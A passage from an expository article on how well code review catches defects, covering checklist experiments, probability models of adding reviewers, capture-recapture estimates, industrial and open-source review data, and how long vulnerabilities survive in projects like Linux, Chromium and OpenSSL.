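The checklists added little or nothing to the instruction, even when one of only seven questions pointed to the flaw. Reviewers had to answer each question with "yes", "no" or "irrelevant", and 22 of the 41 people with the short list still missed the log problem. This seems to conflict with Dunsmore's result, but Dunsmore compared the checklist with other reading techniques, none of which told people what sort of mistake to expect. Here the comparison group already knew to look for security problems. If a checklist works mainly by making reviewers suspicious, it helps less when an instruction has already done that.

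The questions also differed in the knowledge needed to answer them. A reader can tell whether a function uses a value by reading the function, but judging whether a method of scrambling passwords, such as MD5, is safe requires knowledge from outside the code. Among participants who missed the MD5 problem despite having a checklist, lack of knowledge was the most common explanation. One of them had considered MD5 and concluded that it was a good choice.

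Reviewers can also miss defects that don't require expert knowledge. Understanding the negative-number vulnerability takes only basic arithmetic, yet 45 people missed it even though they knew the 145 lines contained a vulnerability. To find it, they had to think of entering a negative number, follow it through the calculation, and realise who would profit. They could skip that work for the SQL injection because they had seen the pattern before. Several of those who found the SQL injection said it was a common flaw and easy to notice. Eight people who missed the negative-number vulnerability had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

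The results of the vacation experiment allow a rough estimate of how much each failure contributed. A reviewer catches a defect only by getting through all three steps, so the catch rate is a product:

$$P(\text{catch}) = P(\text{look}) \times P(\text{suspect} \mid \text{look}) \times P(\text{work out} \mid \text{suspect})$$

If everyone looked at the relevant lines and the warning made everyone suspicious, the share of people who had found the flaw by the end estimates the share who could work it out. That share was 81 percent for the SQL injection (65 of 80 people) and 32 percent for the negative number (21 of 66). Of the people who could work out the flaw, 80 percent found the SQL injection without a warning, and 67 percent found the negative number without one. Most of the difference between the two flaws therefore came from how many people could work them out. The estimate probably exaggerates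 this effect, because a warning about the code in general does not make a reader suspect the right line. Ten of the people who never found the negative number blamed a lack of attention.

No instruction or checklist in these experiments helped much with that last step. In the vacation experiment, people who reviewed code more often did better, as did those who thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code. Both habits take time to acquire, and the experiment doesn't prove that they caused the better results. Years of professional experience made no clear difference.

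In large software, a reviewer can miss a subtle defect at any of the three steps. To catch the inverted check in OpenVPN, a reviewer had to look up what the comparison function returns, suspect the line that used it, and work out that this line let every packet through. If reviewers succeeded at each step 70 percent of the time, they would catch 34 percent of such defects. If they always succeeded at one of the steps, that would rise only to 49 percent.

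## How much additional reviewers help

The best-known argument for adding reviewers comes from Eric Raymond, a programmer who wrote about how volunteers developed the operating system Linux. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of his book *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999), he claimed that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He named this Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux.

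Raymond reasoned that people looking for bugs hardly need to coordinate, so a project can easily add more of them. Each person uses the program differently and brings different knowledge to it. As more people join, a bug that baffles most of them is more likely to be obvious to someone. Torvalds added that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge.

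Raymond cited Linux as evidence for his law. He argued that if the law were false, a system that complex, changed by so many people, should at some point have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. This argument is reasonable for bugs that disrupt ordinary use, because users notice them, but much weaker for subtle defects such as OpenVPN's inverted check, which users had no reason to notice.

### Easy and hard defects

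A simple model shows what the law requires. Suppose that each of $n$ reviewers has the same probability $p$ of finding any given defect, and that one reviewer's success doesn't affect another's. Each reviewer misses the defect with probability $1-p$, and all of them miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

$$P(\text{at least one finds it}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 0.3, five reviewers find 83 percent of the defects and ten find 97 percent, so a large enough group would find almost all of them.

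But this calculation treats all defects as equally easy to find. In the vacation experiment, reviewers found the SQL injection far more often than the negative number. Suppose, then, that a program has equal numbers of easy defects, with $p = 0.55$, and hard ones, with $p = 0.05$. A single reviewer still finds 30 percent on average, but a group does much worse than before:

| Reviewers | Found if every defect has p = 0.3 | Found in the mixed program | Easy half | Hard half |
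|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 55% | 5% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% | 80% | 10% |
| 5 | 83% | 60% | 98% | 23% |
| 10 | 97% | 70% | over 99% | 40% |
| 20 | over 99% | 82% | over 99% | 64% |

With this mix of easy and hard defects, five reviewers together find only 60 percent of the defects and miss 77 percent of the hard ones. Five reviewers would find 83 percent if the defects were all equally difficult, but with this mix it takes about 21 reviewers to find that many.

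Each additional reviewer helps less than the last because the first few find most of the defects that are easy to find. After five reviews, 98 percent of the remaining defects are hard to find. A sixth reviewer would have found 30 percent of the defects in the original program but finds only about 6 percent of those that are left.

The same thing happens with any mixture of easy and hard defects. For two or more reviewers,

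$$\overline{(1-p)^n} \;\ge\; (1-\bar p)^n$$

where the bar means an average over all the defects. The left side is the share that the group really misses, and the right side is the share it would miss if every defect had the average difficulty. Anyone who puts an average catch rate into the simple formula will therefore overestimate what a group can find, unless all the defects are equally hard.

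Taken literally, Linus's Law holds in this model for any defect that a reviewer has some chance of finding, but the number of reviewers needed can be large. One in 33 uninstructed reviewers noticed the log-file flaw in the website registration code. If that is the true rate, a project would need about 75 such reviewers for a 90 percent chance that at least one would notice the flaw, whereas most changes at Google had only one reviewer.

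Some defects may be almost impossible for any available reviewer to find. All 69 students in Dunsmore's airline experiment missed the defect that depended on a subtle feature of Java's standard library. Another 69 students with the same training would probably have done little better, because people who learned programming in the same way tend to lack the same knowledge. Several AI reviewers may similarly miss the same defects.

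Reviewers on a real project may also influence one another. Someone who sees that a respected colleague has already approved a change may read it less carefully, and then the second review adds less than the formula implies.

### Estimating what everyone missed

Capture-recapture, the method of estimating missed defects from the overlap between independent reviews, comes from biology. To count animals, biologists catch some, mark them and release them, then check how many in a second catch are marked. If most are, the population is probably small.

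In code review, one person's findings take the place of the marked animals. If two reviewers find $n_1$ and $n_2$ defects, and $m$ of these are the same, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Suppose Ann finds 10 defects and Ben finds 8, with 5 in common. Ben found half of Ann's defects, which suggests that he finds about half of all defects. The total would then be about 16, twice the 8 he found. Together they found 10 + 8 − 5 = 13, so about three are still undiscovered.

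This formula again treats all defects as equally easy to find. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2000), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, identify this as the assumption that needs the most attention. Suppose the mixed program has 100 defects. Ann and Ben each find 30 on average, but about 15 of the defects are the same, because both mostly find the easy ones. Together they have found about 45. The formula estimates a total of 59, so they conclude that 14 are left when there are really 55.

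The estimate is too low because Ben found half of Ann's defects, which makes him look like a reviewer who finds half of everything. But Ann's defects are mostly easy, and he found only 30 percent of the defects in the whole program. With many defects, the estimate comes out at roughly

$$N_{\text{estimated}} \approx N_{\text{true}} \times \frac{\bar p^{\,2}}{\overline{p^2}}$$

When the probabilities differ, the average of their squares is larger than the square of their average, so the fraction is below one. A defect that neither reviewer could have found doesn't affect $n_1$, $n_2$ or $m$, so it can't affect the estimate.

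Other departures from the assumptions can make the estimate too high. If Ann looks only for security flaws and Ben only for calculation errors, they will have few findings in common even if together they have found nearly every defect. If they have none in common, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

### How well the estimates worked

Eick and colleagues introduced capture-recapture to software inspection in 1992, using it on design documents that inspectors had searched separately before their meeting. According to Briand and colleagues, Eick's team didn't know the true number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors' impressions agreed with the estimates. This is weak support, because inspectors don't directly know what they missed, and the NASA professionals had greatly overestimated their own results. However, Briand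 and colleagues cite a later study by El Emam and others in which such judgments had a median error of zero.

Trials with known errors were less encouraging. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam had people search a text for 38 planted spelling and grammar mistakes. The standard estimate of the total was too low. The researchers then split the mistakes into those that many people had found and those that few had found, and estimated each group separately. One way of splitting them gave a better estimate that was still too low, and another gave one that was too high.

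Briand and colleagues ran a larger test with data from NASA, where professionals had searched requirements documents containing 15 to 29 known defects. Six to eight people had read each document, so the researchers could form every possible group of two or more and compare its estimate with the known number of defects. They tried six ways of calculating the estimate, including some that allow for differences between defects.

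Most of the estimates were too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no method met the researchers' standard of a typical error within 20 percent and no wild overestimates. For groups of three, the method they considered best typically gave estimates that were 27 percent too low. An estimate that low can miss most of the remaining defects. If three inspectors had found 18 of 29 defects, it would put the total at 21, and they would think that 3 defects were left when there were 11.

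For groups of four or more, Briand and colleagues recommended the "jackknife" estimator, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it adds a correction to the number of defects found:

$$N = D + \frac{k-1}{k}\, f_1$$

Here $k$ is the number of reviewers, $D$ is the number of different defects they found, and $f_1$ is the number of defects that only one of them found. A large $f_1$ suggests that all the reviewers missed other defects. The formula helps, but it still undercounts defects that are very hard to find. In the mixed program, five reviewers would find about 60 of the 100 defects, including 16 that only one of them found. The formula then estimates a total of 73, which is 27 too few.

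Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most papers on the subject had evaluated estimation methods and that most of these recommended the jackknife. They concluded that the field still needed practical experience with capture-recapture. Padberg (2002), in *Defect Content Estimation for Inspections*, judged the existing estimates far too unreliable and proposed his own method.

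Capture-recapture may still be useful as a warning. If four reviewers work separately and most of the defects they find are each found by only one person, many more probably remain. But a large overlap is poor evidence that a program is free of subtle defects, because it may only mean that everyone found the same easy ones. Most modern reviews can't use the method because they don't have several people reading the code independently.

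### Team size in a commercial project

The most direct evidence on team size comes from *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (1997). Porter, Siy and colleagues followed 88 inspections over 18 months at Lucent Technologies, where developers were writing a compiler for telephone switching software. They randomly assigned each piece of code, about 300 lines on average, to teams of one, two or four reviewers, and drew the reviewers at random, mainly from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Some pieces went to two separate teams.

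This was real code with an unknown number of defects, so the researchers could not calculate catch rates. Instead, they compared defects found per thousand lines, which is fair on average because the code was assigned to teams at random. They excluded false alarms and style issues, which made up 82 percent of the issues recorded in the meetings.

Teams of two found more defects than single reviewers, but teams of four did no better than teams of two. Dividing four reviewers into two separate pairs didn't help either. The larger teams took more staff time because everyone had to prepare and attend a meeting.

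This result is surprising because reviewers at Lucent rarely found the same defects while preparing. The median overlap was zero in teams of two and in teams of four, which is partly why Porter and colleagues had to abandon capture-recapture. In the model, a third and fourth reviewer add little when they find the same defects as the first two. If four people each find different defects, they should find about twice as many as two people do.

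Members of the larger teams each found about as many defects during preparation as members of the smaller ones. Porter and colleagues suggest that the larger teams lost their advantage in the meetings. Teams of four dismissed a larger share of the issues their members brought than pairs did, possibly including some true defects, and found no more new defects through discussion.

Chance may also have hidden a real benefit of larger teams. Only 13 inspections had a single team of four, and 26 had a single team of two. The typical inspection found 12 defects per thousand lines, which is three or four in a piece of code of average length. With numbers that small, two reviewers can easily find none of the same defects, and a moderate difference between team sizes is hard to detect. The experiment gives good reason to prefer two reviewers to one, but it doesn't prove that adding more is useless.

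### What meetings add

A group that meets might also find defects that none of its members would have found alone, which the independence model leaves out. Fagan thought this effect was the main benefit of an inspection, but later measurements of the share of defects first found in the meeting vary widely. Votta found about 5 percent in 50 design inspections, the software engineer Watts Humphrey reported about 25 percent, and Porter and colleagues found 30 percent in the Lucent experiment.

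They offer several possible explanations for the gap between their result and Votta's. Votta studied inspections of designs rather than code. Design inspections usually have larger teams, which may find more defects before they meet. Reviewers may also prepare more thoroughly for a design inspection because mistakes in a design do more damage.

At Lucent, one reviewer went through the code aloud during the meeting, so everyone effectively read it a second time. They might have found as many new defects by rereading it alone, so even 30 percent doesn't show that discussion helps. According to a column in *Communications of the ACM*, a survey of the research, presented by Bruce Hungerford in 1997, found that meetings delayed projects by two weeks on average and produced none of the expected synergy. In an earlier experiment with students, Porter and colleagues found that the new defects found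 in meetings were offset by others that people had noticed while preparing but never reported to the group.

### Adding different reviewers

If the remaining defects are hard for the current reviewers to find, adding someone with different knowledge makes more sense than adding another person like them. Five ordinary reviewers find 23 percent of the hard defects in the mixed program. Five more of the same kind would raise that to 40 percent, while a single specialist with an even chance of finding each hard defect would raise it to 61 percent.

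Raymond's argument about different kinds of knowledge supports choosing a specialist more than it supports adding many reviewers. The reviewers at Lucent had similar backgrounds, and few of them were highly experienced in the programming language they were reading. A more varied team of four might have done better. But a project can choose the right specialist only if it has some idea of what kind of defect its reviewers are missing.

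Changing what reviewers look for can have a similar effect. By the simple formula, four uninstructed reviewers together would be as likely to find the weak password scrambling in the registration code as one reviewer told to look for security problems. For the log-file flaw, it would take about 20 uninstructed reviewers, although that number is very uncertain because only one uninstructed reviewer found the flaw.

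## What project records show about the defects review catches

Review tools store every comment, and bug trackers list many of the defects that people discover later. Researchers can use these records to study how developers review large software in their everyday work, which the experiments could not do. However, nobody plants defects in an ordinary project or knows how many there are. Projects also rarely assign reviews at random, so it is often hard to tell whether a way of reviewing caused a good result or was only correlated with it.

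### What reviewers comment on

Most review comments are about keeping the code easy to work with. Mäntylä and Lassenius studied nine review sessions at a company that makes engineering software, where each of the three products had more than a million lines of code. About 20 percent of the findings were functional defects, which can make a program fail when it runs. In 23 reviews by students, the share was 13 percent. When the researchers were unsure about a finding and couldn't ask the code's author, they counted it as functional, so the true shares may be a little lower. Most of the other findings were maintenance problems, such as a function in the wrong part of the program or an uninformative name.

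Older records look similar. In the inspections that Siy and Votta studied, 18 percent of the findings were functional defects. O'Neill reported a share of 15 percent across more than 3,000 inspections, although Mäntylä and Lassenius warn that the report describes its methods only vaguely.

These shares are not catch rates, because nobody knows how many functional defects the reviewers missed. The authors in both groups had also tested their code before review, which probably removed many of the defects that show up in ordinary use and left fewer for reviewers to find.

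Comments about maintainability are useful in themselves. In an experiment that Mäntylä and Lassenius cite, programmers took 36 percent longer to fix errors in a badly structured system than in a better structured one that did the same job. But a long list of such comments doesn't mean that the reviewers would have noticed a subtle defect. In 2013, a senior developer at Microsoft told Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird about reviewers who had commented on formatting while missing security issues. Braz and Bacchelli repeat this remark in *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022).

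"Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs" (2015), by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, also uses data from Microsoft. It argues that reviews often find nothing serious enough to hold up a change, and that teams overlook how much time and effort reviews take. Thompson (2017), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security*, calls the paper's title exaggerated.

Comments about security are especially rare. *SeRe* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of Google's browser project Chromium in which 1 percent of review comments were about security. Zhao's team also ran an automatic filter on 373,824 review comments from popular GitHub projects and extracted 6,732 about security, or 1.8 percent. The filter probably missed some.

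Reviewers might seldom mention security because they seldom see a problem with it, or because they aren't thinking about it. Braz and Bacchelli surveyed 182 people with experience of code review, 105 of whom worked on security-sensitive software. When asked what kinds of issues they focused on, only nine mentioned security, but when asked about it directly, 111 said they always considered it. Some of the 111 may have wanted to sound conscientious. The unprompted answers fit better with the website registration experiment, in which reviewers found far more security flaws after being told to look for them.

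### Which vulnerabilities get past reviewers

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* examines reviews that caught vulnerabilities and reviews that missed them in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. The researchers searched about 405,000 reviews from 2011 to 2019 for 105 security-related keywords, then read the promising comments. They found 516 reviews in which a reviewer had pointed out a vulnerability and the author had accepted the criticism. To find reviews that missed vulnerabilities, they took 239 vulnerabilities that developers had later discovered and fixed, and traced the faulty code to 374 changes, all of which reviewers had approved.

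It is tempting to conclude that reviewers caught 516 of 890 vulnerabilities, or 58 percent. But the two numbers come from separate searches, and neither search was complete. A vulnerability that nobody had discovered by 2019 is in neither group. The differences between kinds of vulnerability are more informative:

| Kind of vulnerability | Reviews that caught one | Reviews that missed one |
|---|---|---|
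| Using a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failing to release memory or another resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between tasks that run at the same time | 109 | 13 |
| Incorrect calculation, such as of a size | 65 | 17 |
| Failing to check input properly | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty control of who may do what | 8 | 58 |
| Using a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 |

The researchers concluded that reviewers did well when a few lines of code were enough to reveal the problem, and badly when they needed to understand a larger part of the program or run it. For example, a reviewer can often see within one function that the program reserves memory and never releases it. Noticing that the program uses memory it has already released may require knowing every other place that still refers to that memory. Dunsmore's students had the same difficulty with defects whose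 evidence was in another file.

The search method probably exaggerates some of these contrasts. The keywords included the names of several dangerous functions, but not "validate" or "input", so the search could miss a successful review in which the reviewer told the author to check a value first. A dangerous function that reviewers missed also counted as a failure only if somebody later reported a vulnerability. The contrast between failing to release a resource and using one after its release is less affected by the choice of keywords, because they included "leak" and "dangling", the usual words for these two problems.

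The researchers then looked for other differences between the successful and unsuccessful reviews. They used odds, which are the number of vulnerabilities caught divided by the number missed. Suppose that reviewers caught $c_1$ vulnerabilities and missed $m_1$ in changes meant to fix a bug, and caught $c_2$ and missed $m_2$ in other changes. If the searches found only a fraction $s$ of the successes and a fraction $t$ of the failures, these fractions cancel out when one divides the odds for bug fixes by the odds for other changes:

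$$\frac{s c_1 / t m_1}{s c_2 / t m_2} = \frac{c_1/m_1}{c_2/m_2}$$

This "odds ratio" can therefore be correct even though the data give no catch rate, but only if the searches were equally thorough for both kinds of change.

The odds of catching a vulnerability were 4.55 times as high in bug fixes as in other changes. An even chance in an ordinary change would become an 82 percent chance in a bug fix. Reviewers may have read bug fixes more suspiciously because they knew the code had already contained a bug. Each additional directory a change touched multiplied the odds by 0.76, which would lower an even chance to 43 percent.

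Reviewers were more likely to catch a vulnerability if they had done a large share of the earlier reviews of the same file. But those who had done the most reviews overall did slightly worse. The researchers suggest they may have been tired or hurried. Projects may also give their most experienced reviewers the hardest changes. The number of reviewers made no significant difference, as one would expect if the remaining vulnerabilities were hard for any reviewer to find.

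### Flaws that reviewers raise but nobody fixes

After a reviewer notices a flaw, somebody still has to fix it. Charoenwet and colleagues studied what happened to reviewers' warnings in OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, and PHP, a programming language for websites. With the help of software, they picked out 6,146 comments about coding weaknesses from 135,560 review comments and classified them by hand. Coding weaknesses are mistakes that can lead to a vulnerability, such as a missing check on input.

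Authors tried to fix the weakness in 39 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the project. In another 14 to 26 percent, they dismissed the concern after a discussion cleared it up. In 30 to 36 percent, people acknowledged the weakness but did nothing about it in that change. Some agreed to fix it separately, but in 18 to 20 percent of all cases it remained because they disagreed about how to fix it. In 6 to 9 percent, the project merged the code before the discussion was resolved.

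Some of these weaknesses may have been harmless, and developers may have fixed others later. Still, counting every warning as a defect removed would overstate what review achieves. The problem extends beyond security. Charoenwet and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers neglected 7 to 35 percent of review comments in general.

They also compared the comments with 378 published vulnerabilities in the two projects. Errors in handling memory or other resources made up 17 to 29 percent of the vulnerabilities, but only 4 to 9 percent of the weaknesses that reviewers raised. Reviewers may be poor at noticing these errors, or memory errors may be more likely than many other weaknesses to give attackers a way in, and so more likely to be listed as vulnerabilities.

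### Whether more review goes with fewer defects

If review removes defects, the parts of a program that are reviewed more should have fewer defects after release. McIntosh and colleagues looked for this pattern in three open-source projects, including Qt, a set of tools for building applications. They measured review coverage, the share of changes reviewed, and participation, such as how much the reviewers discussed. According to Thompson, they found that higher coverage and higher participation were both associated with fewer defects.

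Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, reanalysed the Qt data and applied the same method to Google's Chrome browser. For one release of Qt, they built a statistical model from each directory's size, earlier defects, number of authors and several measures of review. The model accounted for 62 percent of the variation in defects between directories, and for 61 percent without the review measures. For the next release, the figures were 66 and 64 percent. The review measures that seemed to matter changed from one release to another. Krutauz and colleagues discussed this with McIntosh, who did not believe that review measures could explain defects better than traditional measures such as size.

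Project records can make review look harmful because code that changes often may also be reviewed more. Chrome required a review of every change, so a directory with many reviews was one that developers had changed often, and each change could introduce a defect. In Chrome 39, directories with fewer than 10 reviews had an 18 percent chance of a defect after release, while those with 36 or more had a 70 percent chance.

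The same problem can make review look more useful than it is. In Qt 5.0, directories with at least two changes that nobody had discussed had a 42 percent chance of a defect, compared with 6 percent for directories with none. Discussion may have helped, but a directory that developers change often is also more likely to have two undiscussed changes.

People also pay more attention to code they consider risky. Thompson cites a study by Meneely and colleagues in which vulnerable files in Chromium tended to have more reviewers. Suppose one part of a program starts with 40 defects and careful review removes half of them, while a simpler part starts with 10 and hasty review removes two. The first part then has 20 defects left and the second has eight. Someone who saw only the remaining defects might think careful review was worse than hasty review.

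Researchers try to correct for this by comparing parts of a program with similar size and history, but they can only correct for risks they have measured, and the correction can hide a real benefit of review. If careless reviews caused a directory's earlier defects, using those defects to predict later ones makes review seem less important than it is. The effect of coverage is also hard to measure in a project like Chrome, where reviewers look at every change. Krutauz and colleagues found that the usual measures of review add little to a prediction of defects, but review may still be effective.

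Thompson avoided the problem of near-complete review coverage by comparing 2,881 GitHub projects, many of which merged some pull requests without review. With factors such as size, age and popularity held constant, ten more unreviewed pull requests were associated with 3.0 percent more reported issues and 1.7 percent more security issues. The typical number of people who commented on a pull request was not significantly related to either. Projects with more comments on specific lines had fewer issues overall, but not significantly fewer security issues.

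These small effects are hard to interpret because Thompson had to count reports rather than defects. Undiscovered defects were not counted, so a neglected program can look safer than one that thousands of people use and examine. Some of the reported issues may not have been defects. There were also too many issues to read, so Thompson used a neural network to estimate how many concerned security. A pull request counted as reviewed even if the second person approved it without reading it.

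For better evidence of causation, Thompson looked for projects that had abruptly started to review more of their changes. All had previously reviewed less than 25 percent. Afterwards, 102 reviewed between 50 and 75 percent, and 42 reviewed at least 75 percent. Thompson compared them with 1,576 projects whose review rates stayed low.

The model predicts fewer later security issues for projects that moved to the middle level of review only if they had more than about 29 issues in the earlier period. The average project had about 13. For a project with 50 earlier issues, the model predicts about 21 later ones if it moved to the middle level and 34 if it did not. For a project with 10 earlier issues, it predicts about 13 with more review and 9 without. Among the projects that reviewed the most, Thompson found no significant effect on security issues.

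Thompson concludes that review may help projects that are already prone to security problems. One plausible explanation for why reports sometimes increased is that review goes along with more participation, so more people use the software and report bugs. If so, reports can rise while the software gets better. Projects may also have started to review more because they were growing or expected trouble.

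### The size and speed of reviews

Over ten months, 50 developers at the technology company Cisco reviewed every change to a conferencing product, in 2,500 reviews. Smart Bear, the company that made the review tool, analysed the data, and AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises the results. Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines when they had more than 200 lines to read. They also found fewer when they read faster than about 400 to 500 lines an hour, which is about three times the pace that Fagan recommended. The article advises people to review at most 400 lines at a time and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes.

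This is sensible advice, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The number of defects found per thousand lines can fall as reviews get larger even if reviewers work equally well. If they found two defects in every review, the rate would be 20 per thousand lines for a 100-line review and two for a 1,000-line review. Large changes may also contain a lot of routine code, which has few defects and which people can reasonably read quickly. Smart Bear also had a commercial interest in concluding that lightweight reviews are effective, and the article refers readers to a book for its statistical methods.

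Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999), in *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, analysed 340 reviews at a Lucent site in Nuremberg, 101 of code and the rest of specifications and designs. They counted the defects found in each review without dividing by the size of the material. The total time reviewers spent preparing influenced this count more than size did, although each additional hour added fewer defects. Successful reviews of Chromium OS also tended to take longer, but there the researchers measured the time until the review ended, which includes waiting.

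More time may well help reviewers find defects, but part of the correlation could arise because finding some defects gives a reviewer a reason to keep looking. In the experiment with NASA professionals and students, where everyone examined the same few programs, those who spent longer did not find more faults.

### Careful authors and shared knowledge

Laitenberger and colleagues point out that a review may find few defects because it was done poorly or because the organisation produces good code. For example, in about 15 percent of the Cisco reviews, the author had written notes to guide the reviewers through the code, and the reviewers found hardly any defects. The authors may have discovered their own mistakes while explaining the code, or the notes may have led reviewers to check only what the author had pointed out.

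Smart Bear examined 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes and thought about effects elsewhere in the program. But the article doesn't report how many defects people later found in this code, so the notes may have both helped authors and misled some reviewers.

Project records may leave out much of what code review achieves. Authors who know that a colleague will read their code may take more care, and the defects they avoid or fix before review don't appear in the comments. Mäntylä and Lassenius add that reviewers learn from reading one another's code. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* gives this some support. Reviewers in that study were more likely to catch a vulnerability in files they had often reviewed, and when they and the author had reviewed each other's work many times.

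Taking more care probably helps authors avoid careless mistakes more than subtle defects. The programmer who wrote OpenVPN's inverted check could have reread the line many times without seeing anything wrong. Shared knowledge is more promising, because a reviewer who knows the rest of the program is more likely to notice that two distant parts conflict. But people acquire that knowledge over many reviews, and a project can lose it when they leave.

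## How long vulnerabilities survive in widely used code

After reviewers miss a vulnerability, people may still find it when they change nearby code, audit the program or test it. Its lifetime runs from the change that introduced it to the change that fixed it. Most of that time usually passes before anyone knows about the flaw. In *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects*, Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues found a median of only nine days between the report and the fix, even in a sample of 94 vulnerabilities that had been slow to become public.

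Data on vulnerability lifetimes exclude any vulnerability that a reviewer caught before the project adopted the code, so they can't show what share of vulnerabilities review catches. They do show how long it takes people to find the ones that the first reviewers missed.

### Tracing a vulnerability to its origin

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) studied 11 open-source projects written mainly in C and C++. They managed to link 5,914 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), about half of those listed for the projects, to the changes that fixed them.

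The origin of a vulnerability is harder to date than the fix, because the programmer who added the flaw didn't know it was one. Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated the date from the fix, using a command called "git blame" that looks up when somebody last changed a given line. Their method has four steps:

1. Ignore the parts of the fix that only affect tests, comments or blank lines.
2. Look up every line that the fix removed or replaced.
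3. Where the fix added code, look up the lines just before and after it, since the flaw may have been a missing check at that point. Skip new functions, which a programmer can put anywhere, and single added lines that are unlikely to matter.
4. Average the dates, giving more weight to changes that came up more often.

If change $i$ has the date $d_i$ and came up $b_i$ times, the estimated origin is

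$$d = \frac{\sum_i b_i d_i}{\sum_i b_i}$$

Suppose a fix from January 2020 replaces two lines, one last changed in January 2012 and the other in January 2018. It also adds a check between two other lines from January 2012. The 2012 change counts three times and the 2018 change once, so the average date, used as the estimated origin, is mid-2013, and the estimated lifetime is six and a half years. If the flaw actually dates from January 2012, the estimate is a year and a half too short.

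Alexopoulos and colleagues measured such errors by trying the method on 1,171 CVEs whose origins developers or researchers had already traced. The true lifetimes averaged 1,248 days, and the estimates averaged 117 days too long. Individual estimates were often wrong by years, with a standard deviation of 933 days, but errors in opposite directions largely cancel out in an average. The researchers calculated a margin of error of about 395 days for an average of 20 CVEs and 176 days for an average of 100, and they didn't report averages for groups of fewer than 20.

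Three quarters of the CVEs in this test came from Linux, and the rest came from the Chromium browser and the Apache web server. The method worked about equally well on all three. The other eight projects, including OpenSSL, had no CVEs with known origins, so the test did not cover them.

### Lifetimes in eleven projects

The average lifetime across all the CVEs was 1,501 days, a little over four years, and the median was 1,078 days. OpenVPN's inverted check lasted almost four years, so it was fairly typical. The table shows some of the projects.

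| Project | CVEs linked to a fix | Mean lifetime in days | Median lifetime in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium (browser) | 1,580 | 758 | 585 |
| Firefox (browser) | 1,498 | 1,339 | 1,082 |
| Linux (core of the operating system) | 1,473 | 1,733 | 1,364 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 144 | 2,602 | 2,509 |
| PHP (programming language) | 281 | 2,872 | 2,676 |
| Tcpdump (network analysis) | 115 | 3,169 | 3,236 |
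| All 11 projects | 5,914 | 1,501 | 1,078 |

Chromium, Firefox and Linux account for 77 percent of the CVEs, so they dominate the overall average lifetime. If every project counts equally, the mean lifetime is 1,943 days.

Alexopoulos and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of how well each project looks for flaws, because lifetimes depend heavily on the age of the code. A project that constantly rewrites its code can't have many ten-year-old vulnerabilities, even if its reviewers are careless.

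Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference in lifetime between kinds of vulnerability within Linux, Firefox and Chromium. Reviewers of Chromium OS were much better at noticing that a program failed to release memory than that it used memory after releasing it, which might lead to different lifetimes. But Alexopoulos and colleagues put both mistakes in the same broad category, so their comparison could not have shown a difference between them.

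### A constant rate of discovery

The lifetimes of all the CVEs together closely follow an exponential curve. On this curve, the share of vulnerabilities that survive for more than $t$ days is

$$S(t) = e^{-t/1501}$$

The share of vulnerabilities that survives five years (about 1,826 days) is $e^{-1826/1501}$, or 30 percent. For ten years it is 9 percent. The exponential curve fits well for lifetimes up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98 percent of the data.

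A quantity declines exponentially when the same fraction of it disappears in each period, as in radioactive decay. For vulnerabilities, this would mean that people find about 22 percent of the remaining ones each year, and that a flaw that has survived for ten years is as likely to be found in the next year as one added yesterday. Alexopoulos and colleagues conclude that their results are consistent with all vulnerabilities in a project being equally hard to find and people discovering them in random order.

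In the experiments, however, some defects were much harder to find than others, which should make the rate of discovery fall with age. This conflict may arise because the data include only vulnerabilities that somebody has found. Suppose people find half of a project's vulnerabilities at a constant rate, and the other half are too subtle for anyone to find. The known lifetimes would fit an exponential curve perfectly and give no sign of the other half. The figure of 9 percent after ten years therefore applies only to vulnerabilities that people eventually found, and the share of all vulnerabilities that survive for ten years must be higher if some are never found.

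The curve also fits single projects less well than it fits the whole collection. On an exponential curve, the median is 69 percent of the mean. OpenSSL's mean of 2,602 days would therefore imply a median of about 1,800, but half of its known vulnerabilities lasted at least 2,509 days, or almost seven years. This may be because people searched OpenSSL much harder after the discovery of Heartbleed in 2014 and found many old flaws.

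OpenSSL is one of the more extreme cases, but the median lifetime is at least 77 percent of the mean in all 11 projects. The estimation method may be partly responsible, because it averages several dates and so rarely produces a very short lifetime. In any case, the constant rate roughly describes many projects combined, and using it to predict how long flaws will last in any one of them is risky.

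### Why other studies found shorter lifetimes

Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, examined more than 3,000 CVEs in 682 open-source projects. Half of the projects had a median vulnerability lifetime above 438 days. A third of all the CVEs had lasted more than three years. The exponential curve of Alexopoulos and colleagues would give a share of 48 percent.

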